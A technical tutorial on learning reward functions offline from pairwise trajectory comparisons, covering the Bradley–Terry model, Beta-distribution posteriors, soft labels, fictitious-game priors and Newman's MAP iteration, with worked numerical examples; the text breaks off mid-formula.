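# Bayesian posteriors over preferences from trajectory comparisons in offline reward learning

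## Learning rewards from a fixed set of trajectory comparisons

Offline preference-based reward learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, from two fixed datasets: recordings of past behaviour, and people's judgements that one recording is better than another. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. A programmer usually writes the reward function by hand, but here a training procedure estimates it from the judgements.

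Learning a reward from comparisons is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where nobody knows how to write a suitable reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Their method was online, meaning that the agent kept acting while it learned and people kept judging clips of its latest behaviour.

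*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard offline setup. The setup starts with a static set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions without rewards. A person compares pairs of equal-length segments from these trajectories and picks the better one or declares a tie. Training then fits a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each step, so that preferred segments tend to get the higher total. The fitted model assigns a reward to every recorded step, including the many that nobody judged, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the trajectories with these rewards.

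A policy trained on a learned reward can do things that no trajectory in the dataset shows in full. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used 1,000 random trajectories, each 200 steps long, of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps per trajectory. After training on preferences for an upright pole, the policy kept it upright and in view for 111 steps. Shin et al. also found that the learned reward hardly matters on many standard benchmarks, because offline algorithms partly imitate whatever is in the data. For one dataset of a simulated hopping robot, an offline algorithm scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 when every reward was the same constant. A good final policy therefore does not by itself show that the reward model was good.

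Shin and colleagues' method still lets the algorithm choose which recorded pairs to ask the person about. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, use "offline" more strictly, to exclude new questions to the person as well as new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh feedback kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Uncertainty matters more with a closed dataset because nobody can ask about a doubtful segment. A method can at most track that uncertainty and account for it when training the policy.

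### From a choice to a reward

Let r(τ) be the trajectory reward, the sum of the step rewards along a trajectory or segment τ (some authors discount later steps). The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers τᵢ to τⱼ with probability

P(τᵢ preferred to τⱼ) = σ(r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps a difference of zero to 0.5 and approaches 0 for large negative differences and 1 for large positive ones. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Newman, 2022, *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*). The Elo system in chess is closely related and uses the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other. For language models the formula is the same, with two responses to one prompt in place of two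 segments.

Suppose the reward model gives τᵢ a total reward of 3 and τⱼ a total reward of 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the model predicts that a person will choose τᵢ over τⱼ about 73 times in 100.

Training compares such predictions with the recorded choices through the cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 if the person chose τᵢ and y = 0 if they chose τⱼ. With P for the predicted probability of τᵢ, the loss on one comparison is

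loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)].

If the person chose τᵢ, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If they chose τⱼ, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all comparisons. This is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

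When people judge a pair many times, the estimated reward difference between τᵢ and τⱼ is the one whose sigmoid equals the observed frequency of choosing τᵢ, if the reward model is flexible enough to reach it. For example, at a difference of 1, each choice of τᵢ contributes 0.269 to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the difference, and each choice of τⱼ contributes −0.731. The size of each contribution is the probability that the model gave to the other outcome. The contributions cancel when people choose τᵢ 73.1% of the time, so the estimate stays at 1.

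The sigmoid is an assumption about how people answer, and probably a rough one. It implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap in quality grows, but a tired contractor can press the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the answer is random. Then a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708 that the person picks the better trajectory, and this probability never exceeds 0.95.

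### Comparisons reveal only differences

If we add 100 to both totals in the example, the rewards become 103 and 102, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.731. Adding any constant to every trajectory reward leaves all predictions and the loss unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the constant, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that the unknown constant does not harm policy optimisation, because raising every trajectory's reward by the same amount does not change which policy is best.

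Adding a constant to each trajectory's total reward is harmless, but adding one to each step's reward can change which behaviour is optimal, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. If every step's reward rises by 1, two eight-step segments both gain 8, so their comparison is unaffected. But in a maze where the episode ends at the exit, the extra point per step rewards the agent for staying inside longer. The original and altered rewards fit equal-length comparisons equally well, though they can lead to opposite behaviour.

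Even unlimited data would leave the reward partly undetermined, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows for people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If they compare only complete trajectories, the reward can still change by potential shaping. This assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with zero at terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In a trajectory's discounted total, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If all starting states have the same Φ, every total changes by the same constant, so no comparison changes. Rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach also stay undetermined, but this hardly matters.

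The noise in people's choices fixes the scale of the rewards. If people never made mistakes, their choices would give only an ordering, and doubling all rewards would fit just as well. Under the sigmoid model of noise, a 73% preference means a reward gap of 1 and an 88% preference means a gap of 2. This depends on people erring in just the way the sigmoid describes, and on judging each pair often enough to estimate a frequency, which a single judgment doesn't allow.

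Xu and colleagues choose the constant so that the rewards of all trajectories sum to zero, which gives each reward value a fixed meaning. An average trajectory then has reward 0. The win probability of a trajectory with reward r is its probability of beating an average trajectory, φ = σ(r). For example, a reward of 1 corresponds to φ = 0.731.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Maximum likelihood returns the single best-fitting reward function, whereas Bayesian updating gives every candidate a probability. For example, suppose the true difference r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ) is −1, 0 or +1. The prior is the belief before seeing any data, here one third for each candidate because nothing favours any of them. A person then compares the pair once and chooses τᵢ. The likelihood is the probability of that choice under each candidate. The posterior is each candidate's prior times its likelihood, divided by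 the sum of these products (0.5) so that the probabilities add up to one.

| Reward difference | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.179 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| +1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.487 |

Maximum likelihood would pick +1 from this list and discard the other two candidates. The posterior also favours +1, but gives it a probability slightly below one half. Averaged over all three candidates, weighted by the posterior, the probability that the next person also chooses τᵢ is 0.571, compared with 0.731 under +1 alone.

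### Two reasons for being unsure

Suppose people have judged a second pair 1,000 times and chosen each segment 500 times. With the same prior, the posterior concentrates on a difference of 0, because the data are more than 10⁵² times as probable under 0 as under either alternative. There is practically nothing left to learn about this difference, but nobody can predict the next choice better than a coin toss.

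The two conditions are usually called epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain. The pair judged once has plenty of both, while the pair judged 1,000 times has only the aleatoric kind. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives a standard way to separate them. The variance of the next answer (coded 1 or 0) is the variance of the predicted probability across candidates, which is epistemic, plus the average variance of the answer under each candidate, which is aleatoric. For the pair judged once, the terms are 0.031 and 0.214, a total of 0.245. For the pair judged 1,000 times, they are practically 0 and 0.250. The totals are almost the same, even though a few more judgements would help a lot with the first pair and not at all with the second.

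Even the 500–500 split could have more than one cause. Every judge may find the segments equally good and guess, or half may firmly prefer one segment and half the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) equates aleatoric uncertainty with disagreement among annotators. The basic Bradley–Terry model uses one reward function for everybody and treats all remaining variation as choice noise, so it fits the split equally well in both cases. A record of who gave which answer could distinguish them, so some of the "irreducible" randomness is irreducible only given what the dataset records.

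Preference datasets for language models often have only one judgement per pair, so they cannot show whether labellers disagree about a pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on several datasets, including one that originally had a single labeller for most comparisons and another that had three to five per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) starts from a dataset with four judgements per pair and keeps one at random to imitate typical practice.

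### Compared once, compared a thousand times

Xu and colleagues measured the unevenness in three gridworlds, small mazes on a square grid. In each maze, they trained one kind of policy to take a short route through a risky region, where the environment replaced the chosen action with a random one 10% of the time, and another kind to take a longer, safe route. They collected 500 trajectories per policy, sampled eight-step segments uniformly, and generated preferences with a rule that favoured the risky route with probability 0.6. They counted how often each distinct segment appeared in a comparison.

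| | Minimum | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 94 | 1,277 |
| Gridworld 2 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 225 | 1,011 |
| Gridworld 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 166 | 617 |

The counts are lopsided despite uniform sampling because the agent's behaviour was uneven. The agent repeats itself on the safe route, so the same segment appears in many comparisons. In the risky region, random actions send it down many different paths, each of which appears rarely. Xu and colleagues built the datasets to have this property, so the table shows how uneven comparisons can get but is weak evidence of how uneven they usually are. Counting comparisons per segment works only because a gridworld has finitely many segments. In a continuous environment two segments are almost never identical, so the relevant number is how many *similar* segments people have judged,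 which is much harder to count.

A maximum likelihood fit uses the number of comparisons, since a segment with 1,000 comparisons contributes 1,000 terms to the loss, but the reward estimate it returns doesn't include that number. For example, one segment might win 3 of 4 comparisons against average opponents and another 750 of 1,000. Fitted separately, both get a reward of log 3, about 1.10, because σ(1.10) = 0.75. (If a segment has one win and no losses, its estimate grows without bound.) For the first segment, the data are only 1.7 times as probable under a reward of 1.10 as under a reward of 0, so it may well be average. For the second, the ratio is above 10⁵⁶. An algorithm that receives only the number 1.10 has to treat the two segments alike, whereas a Beta distribution can distinguish them because its parameters act as counts of wins and losses.

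## Updating a Beta distribution with wins and losses

A Beta distribution describes belief about an unknown probability. Here that probability is φ, a trajectory's chance of beating an average one. The density of Beta(α, β) at φ is

f(φ) = φ^(α−1) (1 − φ)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so all values of φ between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. A larger α shifts belief towards 1, a larger β shifts it towards 0, and raising both together narrows it. The mean is μ = α/κ, where κ = α + β is the concentration, and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1).

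Suppose a trajectory meets average opponents, wins w comparisons and loses l. To write down the likelihood of this record we need two assumptions, which *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a textbook chapter, makes about voters in an opinion poll: the answers are independent of one another, and each has the same probability φ of being a win. The likelihood is then proportional to φ^w (1 − φ)^l. Multiplying it by the prior density gives

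φ^(α+w−1) (1 − φ)^(β+l−1),

which is the density of Beta(α + w, β + l), apart from the constant. The posterior is again a Beta distribution, so the Beta is a conjugate prior for wins and losses, and the whole update consists of adding the wins to α and the losses to β. The order of the answers makes no difference.

| Record | Posterior from Beta(1, 1) | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that φ > 0.5 |
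|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| 1 win in 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.236 | 0.750 |
| 3 wins in 4 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.813 |
| 30 wins in 40 | Beta(31, 11) | 0.738 | 0.067 | 0.999 |

Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate, 0.75, for a trajectory that wins 3 of 4 comparisons and one that wins 30 of 40. Under the posterior, the first has a 19% chance of being below average, and the second has less than a 0.1% chance. The posteriors for 1 win in 1 comparison and 3 wins in 4 have the same mean, so the standard deviation is needed to tell them apart.

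The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of wins. If the prior is Beta(1, 1) and there are w wins and l losses, with n = w + l, the prior mean of 0.5 has weight 2/(n + 2) and the observed share has weight n/(n + 2). The prior's weight is a third after 4 comparisons and about 5% after 40.

Each answer raises κ by 1, but the standard deviation doesn't always fall. After nine wins in nine comparisons, the posterior is Beta(10, 1), with mean 0.909 and standard deviation 0.083. If the trajectory then loses a comparison, the posterior becomes Beta(10, 2) and the standard deviation rises to 0.103, because the loss makes middling values of φ plausible again. So κ measures the amount of evidence but only roughly tracks the distribution's width.

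### Choosing the starting counts

Starting from Beta(1, 1) has the same effect on the mean as adding one invented win and one invented loss to the real record. Laplace derived the resulting formula for the mean, (w + 1)/(n + 2), in the eighteenth century. The main alternative is Beta(½, ½), which Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946. The lecture slides *Bayes I* explain that Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the unknown value. For a single win or loss the information is 1/(φ(1 − φ)), so the density is U-shaped and rises steeply near 0 and 1. Jeffreys' rule produces the same belief whether applied to win probabilities or to rewards, unlike a rule that always picks a flat prior.

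| Record | Mean (deviation) from Beta(1, 1) | Mean (deviation) from Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 | 0.667 (0.236) | 0.750 (0.250) |
| 3 wins in 4 | 0.667 (0.178) | 0.700 (0.187) |
| 30 wins in 40 | 0.738 (0.067) | 0.744 (0.067) |

The choice hardly matters after 40 comparisons but matters a good deal after one. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give the best-known argument for Jeffreys' prior. They compared ways of putting a 95% interval around an observed share. The usual textbook interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the share, which after one win in one gives an interval of zero width at 1. Even with 12 observations and a true probability of 0.5, it contains the truth only 85.4% of the time. The middle 95% of the posterior from Beta(½, ½) contains the truth close to 95% of the time on average, even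 in small samples. (The coverage dips sharply when the true probability is very near 0 or 1, and they propose a patch for this.)

This is a good argument against the textbook interval, but it is not a reason to prefer Beta(½, ½) to Beta(1, 1). If all values of φ are equally common, intervals from Beta(1, 1) cover the truth exactly 95% of the time on average, by construction. The calculations of Brown and colleagues are perhaps more useful here for showing how slowly a record becomes convincing. With Jeffreys' prior, 9 wins in 12 give an interval from 0.471 to 0.924, which still includes 0.5. At the same win rate, it takes 12 wins in 16 to exclude 0.5, and the interval (0.509 to 0.909) barely does so.

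Both of these priors assume that nothing is known in advance. The textbook's polling example instead bases the prior on earlier data. Thirty earlier polls put a candidate's support at around 45%, and Beta(45, 55) roughly matches their spread, so the prior counts as much as 100 voters' responses. If 30 of 50 voters in a new poll support her, the posterior is Beta(75, 75), which has a mean of 0.50, compared with 0.60 from the new poll alone.

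Preference datasets rarely include earlier wins and losses that could set a pair's starting counts. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, note that extra annotations of the pair could serve this purpose but are typically hard to collect. They suggest simulated personas or votes from several preference models as possible substitutes. They use Beta(1, 1) in their own experiments, as do Xu and colleagues.

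### Posterior means as training labels

The same update works for a single pair of trajectories. Here p is the probability that a person chooses τᵢ over τⱼ, and the wins and losses are the numbers of answers for and against τᵢ. The posterior mean of p can then replace the recorded choice as the label when training a reward model.

With a hard label of 1, the cross-entropy loss on a pair with reward difference d is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows. A single answer therefore continues to push the two rewards apart until training stops or other pairs prevent it.

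With a soft label t between 0 and 1 in place of the hard one, the slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − t, which is zero when d = log(t/(1 − t)). One win from Beta(1, 1) gives t = 2/3, so the loss is lowest at d = log 2, about 0.69. After w wins and l losses from the same prior, the best difference is log((w + 1)/(l + 1)), which is always finite. The loss at d = log 2 is 0.637 rather than zero, but this remainder is a constant that does not affect training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that cross-entropy with a soft label equals the KL divergence between label and prediction plus this constant.

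Label smoothing is an old technique that replaces a hard label of 1 with 1 − ε. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that it turns the loss into −log σ(d) + εd, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the reward difference d. They set ε to 0.1 for all pairs, so the loss is lowest when d is log 9, or about 2.20. They found smoothing critical for their reward model, a language model that takes two responses and outputs which is better, although they also cite experiments in which smoothing made language models worse.

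Another kind of soft label is the plain share of raters who chose τᵢ, as in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). With a single rater, this share is the hard label. The table gives the reward difference that minimizes the loss for each kind of label.

| Answers for and against | Plain share | Majority label with ε = 0.1 | Posterior mean from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
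| 1 and 0 | infinite | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| 30 and 10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.04 |
| 40 and 0 | infinite | 2.20 | 3.71 |

The posterior mean is a form of label smoothing. As comparisons accumulate, the pull towards 0.5 weakens and the label approaches the observed share of answers. If people split 75 to 25, the label settles at 0.75 rather than 1.

The posterior mean does not show how many answers it is based on. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the records 1–0 and 3–1 both give a label of 2/3, so a reward model trained on these labels treats the two pairs identically, even though one has four times as many answers. Multiplying each pair's loss by κ, the sum of its posterior Beta parameters, would restore the difference. With this prior, that is equivalent to adding one invented answer on each side of every pair and fitting by maximum likelihood.

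### Evidence from vote counts

*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) tested posterior means as labels for training language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model and treats the scaled change in a response's log-probability as its reward. The main dataset pairs comments on Reddit posts, and each comment's score counts as its number of votes. Under one post about sugar in cheesecake, four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary DPO uses a label of 1 for the higher-scoring comment in any pair. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the posterior mean is 0.91 for 101 against 9, 0.60 for 14 against 9, and 0.52 for 15 against 14.

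They considered drawing a new label from the posterior at every training step, but chose the posterior mean for stability. Sampling would not have conveyed the uncertainty, because the loss is linear in the label. Random labels therefore give the same average gradient as their mean, with added noise.

GPT-4-Turbo judged each trained model's answers to a general set of instructions against those of the model before preference training. The figures are win rates, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

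| Model | Hard labels | Fixed smoothing, ε = 0.3 | Posterior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32.7% | 52.1% | 55.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 57.1% |

For LLaMA, most of the improvement came from smoothing itself, and using the vote counts added about 3 points. For Pythia, fixed smoothing made results worse, while the vote-based labels did slightly better than hard labels, but that difference was within the noise. With LLaMA, the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses kept growing under hard labels and levelled off under posterior means, as expected from the mathematics. I think this is decent evidence that finite targets stabilise training and weaker evidence that the counts themselves help.

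The votes are also doubtful as counts of wins and losses. A Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes plus one, and somebody who upvotes a comment has not compared it with any other, so scores of 101 and 9 are not the same as 110 people choosing between two comments. Cho and colleagues also used a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from 1 to 10, and turned each score s into 2^s votes. Scores of 9 and 7 become 512 and 128 votes, with κ = 642, while scores of 3 and 1 become 8 and 2 votes, with κ = 12. Both pairs rest on one score per response, so κ no longer measures the amount of evidence. The win rate on prompts from that dataset rose from 50.1% to 57.4%, which supports using the size of the score gap but is little reason to treat the votes as counts.

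### One answer per pair

Language-model datasets typically contain one judgement per pair, so the update has only one win or loss to count. This can be true even when all pairs among a few responses to a prompt are labelled, a design that *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes as common. Four responses make six pairs, but each pair may still be judged only once. If every pair is judged once, every posterior is Beta(2, 1) in favour of the winner. The posteriors then all have the same mean and standard deviation, so they cannot show which preferences are more certain.

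With one answer per pair, the adaptive smoothing also becomes constant. A Beta(c, c) prior gives ε = c/(1 + 2c) for every pair, which is 1/3 for Beta(1, 1), 1/4 for Jeffreys' prior, and 0.1 for c = 1/8. The fixed smoothing that Wang and colleagues used is therefore equivalent to a Beta(1/8, 1/8) prior. Choosing ε for such a dataset amounts to choosing the prior, and the data on any one pair cannot determine which choice is right. Hong and colleagues train a network to predict α and β from the text of the responses. For one win with the prior at full weight, they prove that their loss is lowest at a mean of 2/3 and a concentration of 3, which is again Beta(2, 1). Any differences in certainty between pairs must come from what the network learns across pairs.

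Separate Beta distributions for each pair cannot share information across pairs. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and nobody has compared A with C. The Beta for A against C is still Beta(1, 1), with mean 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, reward differences add up. If the soft labels imply that A's reward is log 2 above B's and B's is log 2 above C's, then A's is log 4 above C's, and the probability of preferring A to C is σ(log 4) = 0.8. Averaging over the posteriors for the two differences, with independent priors, lowers this to about 0.77.

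A reward model trained on the soft labels can infer from A over B and B over C that A is preferred to C, because it gives each response one score. It loses the uncertainty about A against C, however, because no pair's Beta contains it. Separate Betas can also represent circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas the best Bradley–Terry fit to one answer of each kind gives all three responses the same reward.

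### Opponents of unequal strength

A trajectory that appears in many pairs can accumulate larger counts. In their gridworlds, Xu and colleagues add 1 to a trajectory's α whenever it wins and 1 to its β whenever it loses, regardless of the opponent. In continuous environments, they train a network to predict α and β. The resulting distribution is meant to describe φ, the chance of beating an average trajectory, but this requires the opponents to be average.

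Suppose trajectory A has reward 1 and is compared only with trajectories of reward 2, while B has reward −1 and is compared only with trajectories of reward −2. The true win probabilities are 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B. In 100 comparisons each, A will win about 27 and B about 73. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the posterior means are 0.275 for A and 0.725 for B, each with a standard deviation of 0.044. The ranking is backwards, and further comparisons of the same kind would narrow the posteriors around the wrong values.

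Drawing opponents at random removes this systematic error, and Xu and colleagues sample their pairs uniformly. A segment with only three comparisons can still meet three strong opponents by chance. Random sampling also leaves a bias in place. If half the opponents have reward 2 and half have reward −2, their average reward is 0, but a trajectory with reward 1 beats them 61% of the time, not 73%, because the sigmoid flattens out against very weak opponents. A pooled record tends to be closer to 0.5 when the opponents' rewards vary more.

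Xu and colleagues use the pooled counts as a prior, which they combine with a Bradley–Terry likelihood. The likelihood accounts for each opponent's reward, but it uses the same comparisons a second time.

### Repeated answers from one judge

If one person answers the same question ten times and always chooses τᵢ, counting these as ten independent wins gives Beta(11, 1), with mean 0.917 and standard deviation 0.077. But if the person is repeating a remembered answer, the ten count as one, and the right posterior for what another person would choose is Beta(2, 1). For cases in between, survey statisticians count m answers with correlation ρ as about m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. At ρ = 0.5, ten answers count as 1.8, and more answers from the same person cannot raise the total above 2.

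The problem is worse when a language model is the judge, because repeated answers are easy to collect. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists asking a model repeatedly and averaging its choices as one way to obtain soft labels. A hundred queries can give a precise estimate of how often that model picks τᵢ, but they provide little evidence of how often people would. If the model tends to pick whichever response comes first, asking a hundred times in the same order makes the posterior narrow around a biased value. Wang and colleagues counter this particular bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

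Answers can be independent even when people disagree. If each answer comes from a different person, drawn at random, the update is correct and p is the share of people who would choose τᵢ, which need not measure how much better τᵢ is. But when a handful of annotators supply most of the answers, the posterior narrows around their preferences.

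## Priors on rewards under the sigmoid link

The Bradley–Terry likelihood accounts for the strength of a trajectory's opponents, because a win of τᵢ over τⱼ contributes the factor σ(r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ)), which includes the opponent's reward r(τⱼ). That reward is also unknown, so our beliefs about one trajectory's reward depend on our beliefs about the others.

### One comparison, two unknowns

Adding wins to α and losses to β works because each answer depends on a single unknown, φ. Suppose instead that trajectories A and B have independent priors on their rewards, and that A wins one comparison against B. The posterior density is proportional to

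p(r(A)) × p(r(B)) × σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The last factor does not separate into a function of r(A) times a function of r(B), so the two rewards are no longer independent.

If both win probabilities have a Beta(1, 1) prior, each reward starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.81. After A beats B, the mean is 0.82 for A and −0.82 for B, both standard deviations are 1.62, and the correlation between the rewards is 0.26. New evidence about B therefore also changes A's expected reward, which rises if B later beats several strong trajectories, even if A is not compared again.

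A dataset with 10,000 trajectories has one joint posterior over 10,000 rewards. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, describe such posteriors as typically intractable, so statisticians approximate them or draw samples from them. Finding only the single best set of rewards takes less computation.

### When maximum likelihood diverges

The rewards that maximise the likelihood can be infinite. If a trajectory has won all its comparisons, a higher reward always makes those results more probable, so the estimate grows without bound. Likewise, the estimate for a trajectory that has lost every comparison falls without bound.

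The estimates can diverge even when every trajectory has both won and lost. The comparisons form a network, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each one. The network is strongly connected if a path of arrows leads from every trajectory to every other. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) explain in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that a finite and unique maximum likelihood estimate exists exactly when the network is strongly connected. For example, suppose a dataset contains recordings of a skilled operator and of a random agent. The comparisons within each group form a strongly connected network, but the operator's recordings win every comparison between the groups. No path leads from the random agent's recordings back to the operator's, so the estimated gap between the groups is infinite. If the dataset had no comparisons between the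 groups, every gap between them would fit equally well.

Language-model datasets often fail this condition completely. If each response appears in one pair and each pair has one judgement, every response has either won or lost its only comparison. A neural network shares information between responses but can still have the same problem. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss, so the rewards keep growing until training stops or a penalty limits them.

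Ranking researchers commonly handle this problem by deleting data. Newman dropped three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance, and kept only the largest strongly connected part of a set of international football results. Deleting data is hardly an option in reward learning, because the unbeaten trajectories may be the best ones.

### From win probabilities to rewards

A prior on rewards keeps the estimates finite, and we can obtain one from the Beta distribution over φ by changing variables. Since φ = σ(r), a small change in r changes φ by dφ/dr = σ(r)σ(−r) times as much. The density of r is the density of φ multiplied by this factor:

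p(r) = [σ(r)^(α−1) σ(−r)^(β−1) / B(α, β)] × σ(r)σ(−r) = σ(r)^α σ(−r)^β / B(α, β).

Here σ(r) is the probability of beating an average trajectory, whose reward is 0, and σ(−r) is the probability of losing to it. So the prior has the same effect as adding to the data α wins and β losses against this average trajectory. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, describes these as fictitious games and notes that a rating system for American college hockey was already using half a win and half a loss per team in 1993.

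The factor dφ/dr raises both exponents by one. Beta(1, 1) is flat in φ, but as a prior on the reward it is the logistic distribution and counts as one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. It peaks at 0 and has 90% of its probability between −2.94 and 2.94. Jeffreys' Beta(½, ½) is wider, with 90% between −5.08 and 5.08. A flat prior on the reward corresponds to α = β = 0, or no fictitious comparisons, and its MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate.

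Giving each trajectory a fictitious win and a fictitious loss against an average trajectory creates a path of arrows from any trajectory to any other through the average one. The network is therefore always strongly connected, and the posterior density has a finite maximum.

The fictitious comparisons can also make the posterior overconfident about questions that the data leave open. Suppose the dataset has 100 recordings of the operator and 100 of the random agent, with no comparisons between the two groups. Many comparisons within each group show that its members are equally good. Under Beta(1, 1) priors, the common reward of each group then has 100 fictitious wins and 100 fictitious losses behind it, so its posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.14. The posterior for the gap between the groups has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.20, although the data contain no evidence about the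 gap. The error comes from treating all 200 rewards as independent draws from one distribution, which is a poor assumption when the recordings come from different policies.

### Newman's iteration

With Beta(1, 1) priors, Newman gives a fast way to find the maximum of the posterior density. Let rᵢ be the current reward of trajectory i, and wᵢⱼ the number of times that i has beaten j. His update, which he writes in terms of exp(rᵢ), is equivalent to

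new rᵢ = rᵢ + log(Wᵢ / Lᵢ), where

Wᵢ = σ(−rᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(rⱼ − rᵢ),

Lᵢ = σ(rᵢ) + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

Each win adds to Wᵢ the probability that the current rewards gave to a loss, and each loss adds to Lᵢ the probability that they gave to a win. The terms outside the sums come from the fictitious win and loss. The reward rises if Wᵢ is greater than Lᵢ, meaning that the wins are more surprising in total than the losses. At the maximum, Wᵢ and Lᵢ are equal.

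In the earlier example, where A beats B once, both rewards start at 0. For A, W is 0.5 + 0.5 and L is 0.5, so its reward rises by log 2 to 0.69. For B, using A's new reward, W is 0.5 and L is 0.5 + 0.333, so its reward falls to −0.51. After two more rounds, the rewards settle at 0.53 and −0.53. The predicted probability that A wins again is σ(1.06) = 0.74, whereas maximum likelihood would put it at 1.

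Newman proved that each update raises the posterior density unless the updated reward already maximizes it given the other rewards. The density has only one peak, so the iteration converges to it from any starting point. Xu and colleagues extended the update to cases where α and β are learned.

The proof requires updating the rewards one at a time. Han and colleagues show that the version without a prior can fail to converge if all rewards are updated at once. For example, suppose A has beaten B three times and lost once, so the gap between their rewards should be log 3. If both rewards start at 0, a simultaneous update raises A by log 3 and lowers B by log 3, so the gap is twice what it should be. The next update returns both to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. If A is updated first and its new value is used to update B, the gap is correct after one round.

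In Newman's simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the iteration needed 185 rounds on average with the prior, compared with 1,560 for Zermelo's older algorithm. Without the prior, it needed only 12. The prior probably slows it down because the real comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards. The common level of all the rewards depends entirely on the fictitious comparisons, and each player has only two of these, compared with about 100 real games.

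The fictitious opponent is average in the sense that, at the maximum, the trajectories' probabilities of beating it average exactly 0.5. The trajectories' rewards need not sum to zero.

### Two records with the same MAP estimate

To see what a MAP estimate leaves out, suppose that all of a trajectory's opponents have a known reward of 0. The trajectory's own reward r is then the only unknown, and the simple update works again. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior density of r is proportional to σ(r)^a σ(−r)^b, where a and b are the total wins and losses, including the fictitious ones. The density peaks at r = log(a/b).

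The mean and variance follow from the moment generating function, which *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) gives as

E[exp(zr)] = Γ(a + z) Γ(b − z) / (Γ(a) Γ(b)),

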